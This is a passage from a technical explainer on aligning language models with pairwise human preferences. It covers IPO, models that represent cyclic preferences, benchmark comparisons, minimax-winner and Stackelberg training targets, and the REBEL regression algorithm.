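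Log odds give a lot of weight to preferences that are already strong. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. At 100% the log odds are infinite, so the optimal policy never produces the losing output, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference policy. A small number of votes can easily give a 100% win rate. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three randomly chosen judges will all pick it 51% of the time. Azar and colleagues argue that reward-based training suffers less from this in practice because the reward model's scores stay finite.

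Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(P) = P. The policy then maximises its average win probability against μ, less the penalty. For each recorded choice, the loss can be written as:

[ln(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − ln(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)) − 1 / (2β)]²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs widens. IPO's loss for a single vote is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β) and rises beyond it. When judges disagree about a pair, their opposing votes set targets of opposite sign, and the best gap for that pair alone is the win margin divided by 2β.

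IPO is therefore the same least-squares fit that separates the ranking part from the cyclic part, with μ as the distribution q. The gap between two outputs settles at (f(y) − f(y')) / (2β). For the worked example with uniform μ and π₀ and β = 0.1, the policy produces output a 63% of the time, c 23% and b 14%. This is much less extreme than the DPO policy, partly because probabilities cover a smaller range than log odds. With β = 0.01, IPO produces output a more than 99.9% of the time.

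IPO thus removes the Bradley-Terry assumption but still ranks the answers. Its objective is well defined even when preferences cycle, because an average win probability always exists. However, the ranking depends on μ, and a majority may prefer another answer to the top-ranked one. The derivation also requires both outputs in a recorded pair to be independent draws from μ. If the data contain no comparisons between a and c, IPO adds the margins 0.6 and 0.2 and treats a as beating c by 0.8, although a loses to c by 0.1.

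### Models that can represent cycles

A preference model can avoid these errors because its predictions don't have to come from a common set of scores. The simplest kind is a language model that takes the prompt and both answers as one text and returns the probability that one answer is preferred to the other.

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to fix two drawbacks of joint judges of this kind. The first is position bias, which means that the probabilities for a over b and b over a may not add up to one. Shuffling the order in the training data reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The second is the number of runs required. Scoring 100 answers with a reward model takes 100 runs, but comparing every pair takes 4,950, or twice as many if the judge reads each pair in both orders.

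Their General Preference Model processes each answer once and represents it as a vector, a list of an even number of coordinates. In two dimensions, a vector v has a length |v| and an angle θ, and the score for one answer against another is:

s(y ≻ y') = |v| · |v'| · sin(θ' − θ)

The preference probability is σ(s). Swapping the answers changes the sign of the sine, so the two probabilities add up to one. Each answer beats those less than 180 degrees ahead of it around the circle, so three vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart, form a cycle. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so each answer beats the next with probability 0.70.

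Vectors of different lengths can reproduce the worked example's 80%, 60% and 55%, for instance with a at (1, 0), b at (0, 1.39) and c at (−0.29, −0.20). With more dimensions, the model adds the scores from several such planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k dimensions are enough to represent any pattern of preferences among k answers. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each vector consists of the answer's reward and a fixed constant.

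The trained version is more restricted because it gives every vector length one and multiplies the scores by factors that depend only on the prompt. In two dimensions, such a model can represent a cycle only if the largest of the three log odds is smaller than the other two combined. The worked example does not meet this condition, since 1.39 is more than 0.41 + 0.20. Four dimensions remove the restriction, because the parts of the vectors that lie in one plane can then have different lengths.

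Huang and colleagues also point out that two dimensions cannot represent three answers that form a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. To beat all three, the fourth would need them to lie within the half-circle ahead of it, but answers within a half-circle cannot form a cycle. Four or more dimensions can represent this pattern if the vectors leave enough room for the winner.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds an ordinary reward to the General Preference Model:

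s(y ≻ y') = r(y) − r(y') + cyclic score(y, y')

A sufficiently high reward lets one answer beat all the others, while the vectors represent any cycle among the rest. Huang and colleagues intend the reward to represent the ranking part of people's preferences and the vectors to represent the cyclic part. This requires the vectors to average zero over the outputs, because otherwise the cyclic score gives some answers an overall advantage.

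In practice, the average was not zero. For a model built on Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, it was about (0.13, −0.51), a vector of length 0.53, where the maximum is 1. So the vectors had also learned some of the ranking. This doesn't make the predictions worse, but it means the size of the second term doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

### Accuracy on artificial cycles

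Zhang and colleagues tested whether their model could learn cyclic preferences by constructing some from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model had rated answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers to the same prompt where each beat the next on some criterion and the last beat the first. They labelled each pair using a criterion that produced the cycle, so a might beat b on honesty, b might beat c on helpfulness, and c might beat a on another criterion. They built four datasets, each based on three of the four criteria and containing between 216 and 363 instances.

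Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on top of Gemma 2B. The General Preference Model reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, and the Bradley-Terry reward model reached 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. If the test included all three, the reward model's highest possible accuracy was 67%, and three of its four results were close to that, though the paper compares them to random guessing.

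The perfect scores show that the vectors can represent cycles and that ordinary training finds suitable vectors. They are weaker evidence that the model can predict cycles for new prompts, because Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 passes over each small dataset and tested on other pairs from the same dataset. The cycles also come from switching criteria between pairs. A person comparing the same answers would weigh several criteria at once, and might not have cyclic preferences.

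Huang and colleagues used the same source to build cycles of three answers, and added a fourth answer that was better than all three on the chosen criteria. The models first learned the three comparisons with the best answer, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. A two-dimensional General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle. Huang and colleagues describe no Bradley-Terry result for this test, but a ranking could get five of the six comparisons right, or 83%. A test made up mainly of comparisons with clear winners would therefore hide most of the errors that a reward model makes on cycles.

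### Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks

The ability to represent cycles has made little difference on ordinary benchmarks. The original *RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer. Zhang and colleagues reported that replacing a Bradley-Terry reward model with the General Preference Model raised the score on this benchmark from 74.85% to 82.29% for Gemma 2B, but only from 90.56% to 91.90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

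Most of the gain for Gemma disappeared when Huang and colleagues retrained the models on a similar collection of about 80,000 comparisons. Their Bradley-Terry model scored 79.76%, and the better of their two General Preference Models scored 80.99%. The General Preference Model's scores were similar in the two studies, so the large gap in the first study came mainly from a weak Bradley-Terry baseline. In any case, a benchmark with one pair per prompt cannot contain a cycle, so some reward function could answer every question correctly.

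The newer benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth area, called Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good model scores all correct answers above all wrong ones without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. The overall score is the average of the six areas, regardless of how many prompts each contains. Huang and colleagues obtained these results:

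| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model, 2 dimensions | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference Model, 4 dimensions | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, 2 dimensions plus reward | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, 4 dimensions plus reward | 57.12 | 70.67 |

With Llama, the best hybrid beat the Bradley-Terry model by 0.85 points. If the prompts are a random sample, each model's average score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise because all models answered the same questions, but a 0.85-point difference could still easily be chance. The hybrid gained about four points on both factual accuracy and staying on topic, and lost more than four on mathematics.

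Huang and colleagues emphasize the result on Ties, where the hybrid scored 74.51% and the Bradley-Terry model 73.53%. They take this as evidence that the hybrid handles equally good answers better, but the difference is only one prompt out of 102.

Changes to the hybrid unrelated to representing cycles had effects of a similar size. Removing the requirement that vectors have length one lowered the Llama score by 0.97 points in the smaller version and raised it by 0.58 in the larger one, to 71.25, which was higher than any result for the complete model. The hybrid came first with both language models and on both benchmarks, so it may have a small real advantage, but the extra flexibility of a second output could explain that advantage even if the data contained no cycles.

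The training data seem to matter much more than the form of the model. Malik and colleagues list a score of 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which is 13 points above the best hybrid of the same size.

RewardBench 2 also could not give a model a higher score for representing cycles, because its questions have right and wrong answers. Malik and colleagues chose this design partly because preferences between answers are subjective. A function that scores correct answers above wrong ones would be perfect on the five areas where each question has one correct answer, and could be perfect on Ties too. The nearly equal scores of 70.10 and 70.08 therefore suggest that a model that can represent cycles can rank answers about as well as one without that ability. They don't show whether it predicts people's choices better when those choices form a cycle.

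## The minimax winner as the target when no answer is best

Even if a preference model represents a cycle correctly, the developer must still decide what the policy should do when every answer loses to some other answer. The most common proposal is to train towards a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### A game between two policies

Suppose two players each choose a policy for the same prompt. Each policy produces an output, and a randomly drawn judge picks the one they prefer. The first player's payoff is the average win margin between the two policies:

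l(π, π') = Σ π(y | x) · π'(y' | x) · l(y, y')

The sum runs over all pairs of outputs, and the second player's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign. A minimax winner is a policy whose margin against its strongest opponent is as large as possible.

Rock, paper, scissors is a game of this kind. Any fixed choice loses to another, but a player who picks each option at random a third of the time cannot lose on average. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that every finite game with opposite payoffs has a solution like this if the players may randomise. Let v be the largest average margin that the first player can guarantee. By von Neumann's theorem, v is also the smallest margin to which the second player can limit the first. The second player has the same options and can guarantee the same margin, which limits the first player to −v. So v = −v, and v must be zero.

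A policy that guarantees zero works equally well for either player. If both use it, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the symmetry between the players to train one policy against itself instead of two policies against each other.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from being a minimax winner:

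DG(π) = max l(π', π) − min l(π, π')

The maximum and minimum are both over all opponents π'. Swapping the policies changes the sign of the margin, so the gap is twice the best opponent's margin. It is enough to check opponents that always give the same output, because a mixture's margin is an average of theirs.

### The solution of the worked example

When three answers form a cycle, each answer's probability in the minimax winner is proportional to the win margin between the other two. In the worked example, these margins are 0.2 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.6 for c. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 2/9, 1/9 and 6/9. Against this mixture, every answer has a margin of zero:

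a: (1/9) · 0.6 − (6/9) · 0.1 = 0

b: −(2/9) · 0.6 + (6/9) · 0.2 = 0

c: (2/9) · 0.1 − (1/9) · 0.2 = 0

| Policy | Best opponent | Opponent's margin | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | c | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Always b | a | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Always c | b | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Each answer a third of the time | a | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 2/9 a, 1/9 b, 6/9 c | none | 0 | 0 |

Reward-based training would instead produce a model that always gives answer a, which loses to c 55% of the time, if all three pairs had the same number of votes and there were no divergence penalty.

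### From elections to language models

The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the same solution for elections in 1965. Peter Fishburn analysed it in 1984 under the name maximal lotteries. The majorities determine a probability for each candidate, and a random draw picks the winner. In 2015, Miroslav Dudík and colleagues applied it to dueling bandits, a learning problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. They called the solution the von Neumann winner.

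Munos and colleagues proposed the minimax winner as a target for language models in 2023, and Swamy and colleagues soon afterwards applied it to simulated control tasks. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) made the connection with voting explicit. In one of its experiments, a language model trained on cyclic preferences among three colours named each colour about 33% of the time.

### What the minimax winner guarantees

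The case for this target is that a minimax winner exists whatever people prefer, it is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, no policy beats it on average, and it gives minorities some of what they want.

Von Neumann's theorem implies that a minimax winner exists for any finite list of outputs, such as all texts up to a given length. Ties can leave more than one minimax winner, but each guarantees a margin of at least zero.

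The claim about Condorcet winners is also sound. If one output beats all the others, any policy that sometimes produces something else loses on average to a policy that always produces that output. The minimax winner is therefore useful even when preferences contain no cycle. In the five-judge example, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks u first even though w beats every other answer by majority vote, while the minimax winner always gives w. Liu and colleagues prove that when there is no Condorcet winner and no tie, the minimax winner mixes at least three outputs.

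Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, examine which of these properties still hold when the payoffs are inaccurate. The solution is still the Condorcet winner as long as the payoffs have the right winner for every pair, however wrong the margins are. The minimax winner also produces only outputs from the Smith set, the smallest group of outputs whose members all beat everything outside it. To preserve that property in general, a preference model's probabilities for y over y' and for y' over y must add up to one, and Shi and colleagues note that several models in use don't ensure this.

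By definition, no policy beats the minimax winner, but the minimax winner may only tie with other policies. In the worked example, every answer has a margin of zero against it, so every policy that uses only these answers ties with it. If the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, training all the way to the minimax winner leaves the win rate against the reference policy at 50%, while always giving answer a would raise it to 58%. The minimax winner beats a particular opponent only if that opponent sometimes gives answers that lose to the minimax winner.

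The claim about minorities is the weakest. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the minimax winner always gives that answer and never the ones the other 49% prefer. A cycle produces a mixture of answers, but its probabilities don't match the shares of people who like each answer best. In the worked example, 45% of judges rank a first, 20% rank b first and 35% rank c first, while the minimax winner gives these answers 22%, 11% and 67% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth transformation of the payoffs can make the equilibrium match such a target in general, even if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

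Liu and colleagues are more optimistic because, under the Luce model, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. But this result, like their theorem on cycles, applies to a small panel of judges. For the population the judges come from, the minimax winner is the answer with the largest weight.

The lack of variety matters when users can ask for several answers and keep the best. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show that the Nash policy is optimal for one answer but may gain almost nothing from more, since it can return the majority's favourite every time. They construct other policies for which a user shown k answers likes at least one as much as any rival policy's single answer with probability at least k/(k + 1). This bound is 75% for three answers and is the highest any method can guarantee.

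Another argument for the minimax winner is based on how much people value the answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a Bradley-Terry model, with their utilities multiplied by a number s. With s = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the policy's average utility.

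For large s, the minimax winner has a distortion of about s/2, and no method can guarantee less if each user supplies only one comparison. Reward-based training has a distortion of at least about s. When the policy must also stay close to a reference policy, the minimax guarantee stays the same, but the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with s. These are worst cases, so they don't show which method gives people higher utility in practice. Pairwise votes lose so much information about utility that, with s = 5, the best policy's average utility can be about 2.5 times that of even the minimax winner.

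### Costs of this target

In the worked example, the minimax winner gives answer c two thirds of the time, although a has the highest average margin and c's is slightly negative. This is because a beats b so heavily and c is the only answer that beats a. The mixture needs six times as much c as b to keep a from beating it on average.

The policy can give an answer less often when more judges prefer it to another. If the share of judges who prefer a to b rose from 80% to 85%, the probability of a would fall from 22% to 20%, and that of c would rise from 67% to 70%.

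Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium responds more smoothly than reward-based training to changes in the population. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. When one group becomes slightly larger or smaller than the others, the reward optimum jumps from one answer to another, while the equilibrium's probabilities change only slightly. But the equilibrium can also jump if a majority reverses. In the worked example, if c's lead over a shrank towards zero, the minimax winner would approach 25% a and 75% c. Once a took the lead, it would become the Condorcet winner and its probability would jump to 100%.

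Such a reversal can easily happen by chance, because developers solve a game estimated from data. If nine judges compared a with c, there is a 38% chance that most of them would favour a, although 55% of the population prefers c. If that happened and the other two majorities matched the population's, the developer would train towards a alone.

The resulting harm is limited if the estimates are fairly accurate. If every estimated margin is within δ of the true one, no opponent can have a true margin above δ against the solution of the estimated game, because none has a positive estimated margin against it. But this bound requires an accurate estimate for every pair of outputs that the policy or an opponent could produce.

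Existing preference models fall well short of that. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) averaged the predictions of five General Preference Models and found that the average picked a different answer from the language model that had supplied the labels on 24.3% of unseen comparisons. The paper also describes a simple case in which a reward function fits people's preferences perfectly. With K answers and the same number of votes, its bound on the largest error is about √K times higher for a model that estimates each pair separately than for one that estimates a score for each answer, because a score combines the votes from all comparisons involving that answer. If cycles are rare, a preference model may therefore introduce more errors than it removes.

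Pásztor and colleagues object to the minimax winner's randomness, which may be undesirable where people need consistent answers. Language models already sample their answers, but the minimax winner would keep giving different answers to the same question even after unlimited training. Swamy and colleagues see randomising as fairer, since no large group is then consistently unhappy. But their own example of a population split equally between two options doesn't require randomising, because every policy is then a minimax winner, including one that always picks the same option.

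### Average win rate and the regularised equilibrium

A developer could instead maximise the average win rate against a fixed distribution of outputs, as IPO does. This amounts to ranking outputs by their Borda count. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the method is appealing because it favours compromises that are acceptable to most people over answers that divide them. The traditional criticism of the Borda count is that it rewards blandness.

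In the worked example, the Borda count picks a, which seems reasonable because a loses to c only narrowly. But it picks b instead if c appears often enough in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues stress that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Adding copies of c would not change the probabilities that the minimax winner gives to a and b, and the copies would share the remaining 6/9.

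Some developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry fit then ranks answers by the number of majorities they win (the Copeland rule). The three answers in the worked example tie under this rule, so training leaves the reference policy unchanged.

Munos and colleagues keep the game but penalise both players for moving away from the reference policy:

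P(π ≻ π' | x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π' ‖ π₀)

Here P(π ≻ π' | x) is the average preference probability between outputs of the two policies. They prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π | x) / β)

An output's probability therefore depends on how often it beats the policy's own outputs. The table compares this equilibrium with IPO. Both the reference policy and IPO's fixed opponent give the three answers equally often.

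| Target | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| Regularised equilibrium, β = 0.1 | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| IPO, β = 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Regularised equilibrium, β = 0.01 | 27% | 9% | 64% |
| Minimax winner | 22% | 11% | 67% |

With the larger penalty, answer a is the most common under both methods. The choice between them matters much more when the penalty is small. The penalty's drawback is that other policies can beat the regularised equilibrium. At β = 0.1, always giving answer a would win against it about 52% of the time.

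### Letting one policy answer first

In December 2025, Pásztor and colleagues proposed a Stackelberg game, in which the players move in turn. A Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it before trying to give a better one. The Leader therefore gains nothing from randomising. Without a penalty, its best choice is the answer whose worst defeat is smallest. In the worked example this is a, which loses by 0.1 at worst, compared with 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c. The Follower replies to a with c, to c with b, and to b with a.

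This suits users who can ask for another attempt. Suppose three equally large groups have rankings that together form a cycle, and a user wants their own favourite of the three answers. Two independent samples from the minimax winner include that favourite 56% of the time, and three samples include it 70% of the time. If the Leader answers first and the Follower then replies, two answers include it 67% of the time and three always do, because each reply is the next answer in the cycle.

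However, the Leader's own answer can be poor. Suppose three answers beat one another in a cycle by 65% to 35%, and each beats a fourth answer by 55% to 45%. The fourth loses to all three, but its worst defeat is narrower than theirs, so the Leader chooses it, while the minimax winner gives it zero probability.

Pásztor and colleagues tested their method on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with their preference model as the judge. The Leader won 50.3% of comparisons with a policy trained by the Nash method of Munos and colleagues, so the two were practically equal. The Follower won 59.4% against the Nash policy and 60.5% against the Leader, partly because it made a second attempt after seeing the first answer, which the Nash policy didn't do in this comparison.

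With an 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower again scored higher than the Leader on AlpacaEval (44.6% against 35.0%, adjusted for answer length). But it was less accurate on a test of following explicit instructions, such as limits on length (61.9% against 71.7%).

In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues generalised the game to other payoffs, with preference as a special case. In their main version, the Follower looks for replies on which several preference models disagree, and the Leader tries to give answers that leave little room for disagreement. They intended this mainly to find comparisons for people to label.

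Although this Leader was never trained to win comparisons, a language-model judge preferred its answers to a Nash policy's 54.9% of the time and to those of Pásztor and colleagues' Leader 50.7% of the time. With 500 test prompts, the second result is effectively a tie. The first is harder to interpret because the new Leader trained for 500 steps and the Nash policy for only 63. Still, the new Leader did about as well as policies trained to win, which suggests that training details can matter as much as the choice of target.

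### Whether to respect a cycle or correct it

The case for respecting cycles is strongest when they come from consistent people with different tastes. Nobody in the worked example's four groups has made a mistake that needs correcting. A policy that always gives answer a goes against the same majority every time, the 55% who prefer c to a. Any policy must go against some majority, but the minimax winner at least varies which one. Halpern and colleagues likewise criticise the usual approach for treating conflicting judgments as noisy observations of a single truth, although they accept that it has worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

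A cycle in one person's choices looks more like an error. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a could pay a little for each swap and end up with the answer they started with. If the cycle arises because they overlook small differences, as Tversky's participants apparently did, they might want a developer to correct it. For questions of fact, such as which of two cities is larger, a cycle must contain a mistake, and randomising among the answers would preserve it.

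Formenti and colleagues argue that a preference probability should be interpreted as one decision maker's degree of belief that y is better than y'. Preferences can still be cyclic under this reading. Someone might be unsure which of the four rankings in the worked example is right, and give each a probability equal to the share of judges who hold it. Their preference probabilities would then be the same as those of the four groups, including the cycle. But this person has much less reason to randomise, because they could choose the answer with the highest expected value. They would need to know how much better each answer is, which can't be worked out from pairwise votes alone.

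A developer also cannot tell from the preference probabilities whether people waver between rankings or belong to groups with firm opinions, because both can produce the same percentages. To find out, the developer would need to record who made each judgment and ask the same people again.

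## Policy optimisation as regression on relative rewards

Gao and colleagues developed REBEL (regression to relative reward based reinforcement learning) to move a policy towards the target a developer has chosen. The basic form requires a reward r(x, y), usually from a trained reward model. Their extension to intransitive preferences keeps the same regression but changes the reward.

### From the objective to a squared loss

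REBEL works in rounds. If πₜ is the policy at the start of a round, the ideal next policy maximises:

average of r(x, y) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ πₜ)

The step size η is positive, and 1/η weights the penalty, as β does in the usual objective. The penalty is for moving away from the current policy πₜ rather than the original reference policy π₀, so it limits how far the policy moves in each round but not over the whole run.

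The solution has the same exponential form as for the usual objective, here with its normaliser written out:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) = πₜ(y | x) · exp(η · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the average of exp(η · r(x, y)) over outputs from πₜ, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives an identity that explains why no other policy does better. For any policy π, the objective equals:

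(1/η) · [ln Z(x) − KL(π ‖ πₜ₊₁)]

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals πₜ₊₁.

The fitted Bradley-Terry scores in the worked example were 0.34 for a, −0.27 for b and −0.07 for c. Starting from equal probabilities with η = 1, the solution multiplies them by 1.40, 0.76 and 0.93 and then rescales them, which gives 45% a, 25% b and 30% c. This takes a few seconds with three answers, but a language model can produce far too many texts to compute Z(x) by summing over them. Its probabilities also come from shared parameters, so a developer cannot set them one text at a time.

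Gao and colleagues therefore turn the solution around, as the derivation of DPO also does. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = (1/η) · [ln(πₜ₊₁(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)) + ln Z(x)]

The unknown term ln Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the output. Subtracting the same equation for another output y' to the same prompt removes it:

r(x, y) − r(x, y') = (1/η) · [ln(πₜ₊₁(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)) − ln(πₜ₊₁(y' | x) / πₜ(y' | x))]

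Everything in this equation is easy to compute for a given pair. To save space, write h for the expression in square brackets, with the policy in training, π, in place of πₜ₊₁. It measures how much more the log-probability of y has risen than that of y' since the start of the round. REBEL's loss for the pair is:

[h/η − (r(x, y) − r(x, y'))]²

Answer a has a reward 0.61 higher than answer b. At the start of the first round, h, the rise in a's log-probability minus the rise in b's, is zero, so the loss is 0.61², or about 0.37. The loss reaches zero when h is 0.61.

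### The algorithm

Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts. For each prompt, sample one output y from the current policy πₜ and another output y' from a base distribution μ.
2. Compute the reward of both outputs.
3. Starting from πₜ, adjust the policy's parameters by gradient descent to reduce the total squared loss over the batch.
4. Use the resulting policy as πₜ₊₁ in the next round.

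The developer can choose μ. If μ is the current policy, both outputs are new samples and training is fully online. The developer can also set μ to a fixed collection, such as answers written by people, because a language model can compute the probability of text it did not write. Gao and colleagues used the current policy in most of their experiments. In one variation, they sampled five answers to each prompt and paired the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one.

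### Why a pair is enough

Taking the difference between two outputs has the same effect as estimating the normaliser from the data. Zhang shows that when both outputs come from the same policy, the pairwise loss is proportional to the variance of r − (1/η) · ln(π/πₜ) across outputs for a prompt. This variance is zero when the quantity is the same for every output, so the regression leaves one constant free for each prompt, and training does not require its value.

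Some developers instead approximate the normalising constant. The Chinese company Moonshot replaced it with the average reward of the sampled answers when training its language models Kimi K1.5 and K2. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes the solution in the same way as adding a second penalty, based on the squared change in each output's probability relative to its old value. The policy therefore changes less at each update.

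The difference can be large. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and η = 10. The exact solution raises the success rate to 99.96% in one round, while regression with the average reward raises it to about 75%. The smaller step may well be preferable when a developer has only a few samples, since Xu and colleagues find it less sensitive to estimation errors. REBEL's subtraction keeps the original target, but the developer still has to choose a sensible step size.

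### What an exact fit would achieve

If the regression fitted every possible pair perfectly, each round would produce the exponential solution. This update is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that lets the developer choose how to measure the length of a step. Measuring it by KL divergence suits probabilities, because each update multiplies them by positive factors and none can become negative. After t rounds with a fixed reward, the policy is proportional to:

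π₀(y | x) · exp(t · η · r(x, y))

Ten rounds with η = 1 therefore give the same policy as a single round with η = 10. The average reward never falls from one round to the next. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a limit on the remaining shortfall from the best possible average reward:

shortfall after t rounds ≤ ln K / (η · t)

For one prompt, K is one divided by the probability that the starting policy gives a best output. In the worked example K is 3, so the shortfall after ten rounds with η = 1 is at most 0.11. The actual shortfall is 0.008, because with exact updates the shortfall eventually shrinks exponentially. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) gives the long-run factor per round as exp(−η · Δ), where Δ is the gap between the best output and the next best. Here Δ is 0.41, so each round multiplies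 the ratio of c's probability to a's by 0.66.

Measuring the penalty from the latest policy also helps avoid a failure of simpler methods such as REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which raises the average reward by following its slope. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the starting policy gives the best output at least a sixth of the time, yet REINFORCE first drives that probability almost to zero. The average reward keeps rising because mediocre outputs replace bad ones. Training then stalls because the policy hardly ever produces the best output and so can't learn from it. A penalty for leaving the starting policy does not prevent this.

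The exponential solution avoids this failure because it multiplies the probability of the best output by the largest factor. Huang and colleagues prove that a version of REBEL that samples both outputs from the current policy also avoids it, if the policy and the reward are simple functions of the same fixed features. Large language models don't meet that condition, but the proof supports REBEL's choice of reference policy.

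### The natural policy gradient as one step of the regression

Gao and colleagues also connect REBEL to the natural policy gradient, an older method on which PPO builds. An ordinary gradient step limits how far the parameters move, but parameter changes of the same size can alter the outputs slightly or drastically. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes affect the policy's probabilities.

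REBEL leads to the same update if one replaces h by a straight-line approximation. For a small change δ in the parameters:

h ≈ [∇ln π(y | x) − ∇ln π(y' | x)] · δ

Here ∇ln π is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the parameters, evaluated at the current policy. With this approximation, the loss becomes an ordinary linear least-squares problem, and solving it once is a single step of the Gauss-Newton algorithm. When both outputs come from πₜ, the solution is:

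δ = η · F⁻¹ · average of [∇ln π(y | x) · A(x, y)]

F is the Fisher matrix, and the advantage A(x, y) is the reward of y minus the policy's average reward for prompt x. This formula is the natural policy gradient. If y' comes from another distribution μ, the same formula holds with the averages, including the one in F, taken over an equal mixture of πₜ and μ.

For the three answers, the approximation is exact if each answer has its own parameter and a probability proportional to the exponential of that parameter. Differences in log-probability are then differences between parameters, so one Gauss-Newton step adds η · r(x, y) to each parameter and reaches the exponential solution. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) likewise notes that the natural policy gradient and mirror descent with KL divergence are identical for policies of this kind.

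A neural network has no such simple structure, and with seven billion parameters, the matrix would have 49 billion billion entries. REBEL avoids the matrix by running ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss, but a few steps of gradient descent won't necessarily reach the same parameters as a Gauss-Newton step.

### The second output as a baseline

Policy gradients estimated from samples are noisy, partly because the overall level of the reward affects them. Suppose we add ten to the three answers' fitted scores, giving 10.34, 9.73 and 9.93. All three scores are high, so REINFORCE makes whichever answer it samples much more likely. These increases cancel out only over many samples, leaving the small advantage of a.

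Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise. REBEL uses each output's reward as the baseline for the other. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the two outputs are independent, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own outputs, so its product with the reward of an independent sample also averages to zero.

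In the example with a uniform policy, the true gradient for the parameter of answer a is 0.11. An estimate from two samples has a standard deviation of 3.4 without a baseline and 0.13 when each reward serves as the other's baseline. But a single reward is a noisy baseline. With the original scores, which already average zero, the standard deviation without a baseline is only 0.06, so subtracting the other reward roughly doubles the standard deviation. Subtracting it helps most when rewards share a large offset, as they often do, because a Bradley-Terry model leaves the offset arbitrary and some prompts get higher scores than others.

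REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the same idea. For each of k outputs to a prompt, it subtracts the average reward of the other k − 1. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applied RLOO to language models, points out that these averages do the work of a learned estimate of the expected reward. With k = 2, the update direction is:

½ · (r(x, y) − r(x, y')) · [∇ln π(y | x) − ∇ln π(y' | x)]

At the start of a round, REBEL's loss has this same gradient, up to a constant factor, if both outputs come from the current policy. The methods differ only after the first update on a batch. Repeating the RLOO update would keep the same weight on the gradient, while REBEL's weight shrinks as h approaches its target and changes sign if h overshoots. Gao and colleagues made four passes over each batch in their summarisation experiments, so this difference could matter there.

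The REBEL paper attributes the method's advantage over RLOO to the Fisher matrix. That explanation applies to the Gauss-Newton version, but the experiments used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that does not compute this matrix. The limit on h seems a more direct explanation for any advantage.

### Comparison with PPO and direct preference optimisation

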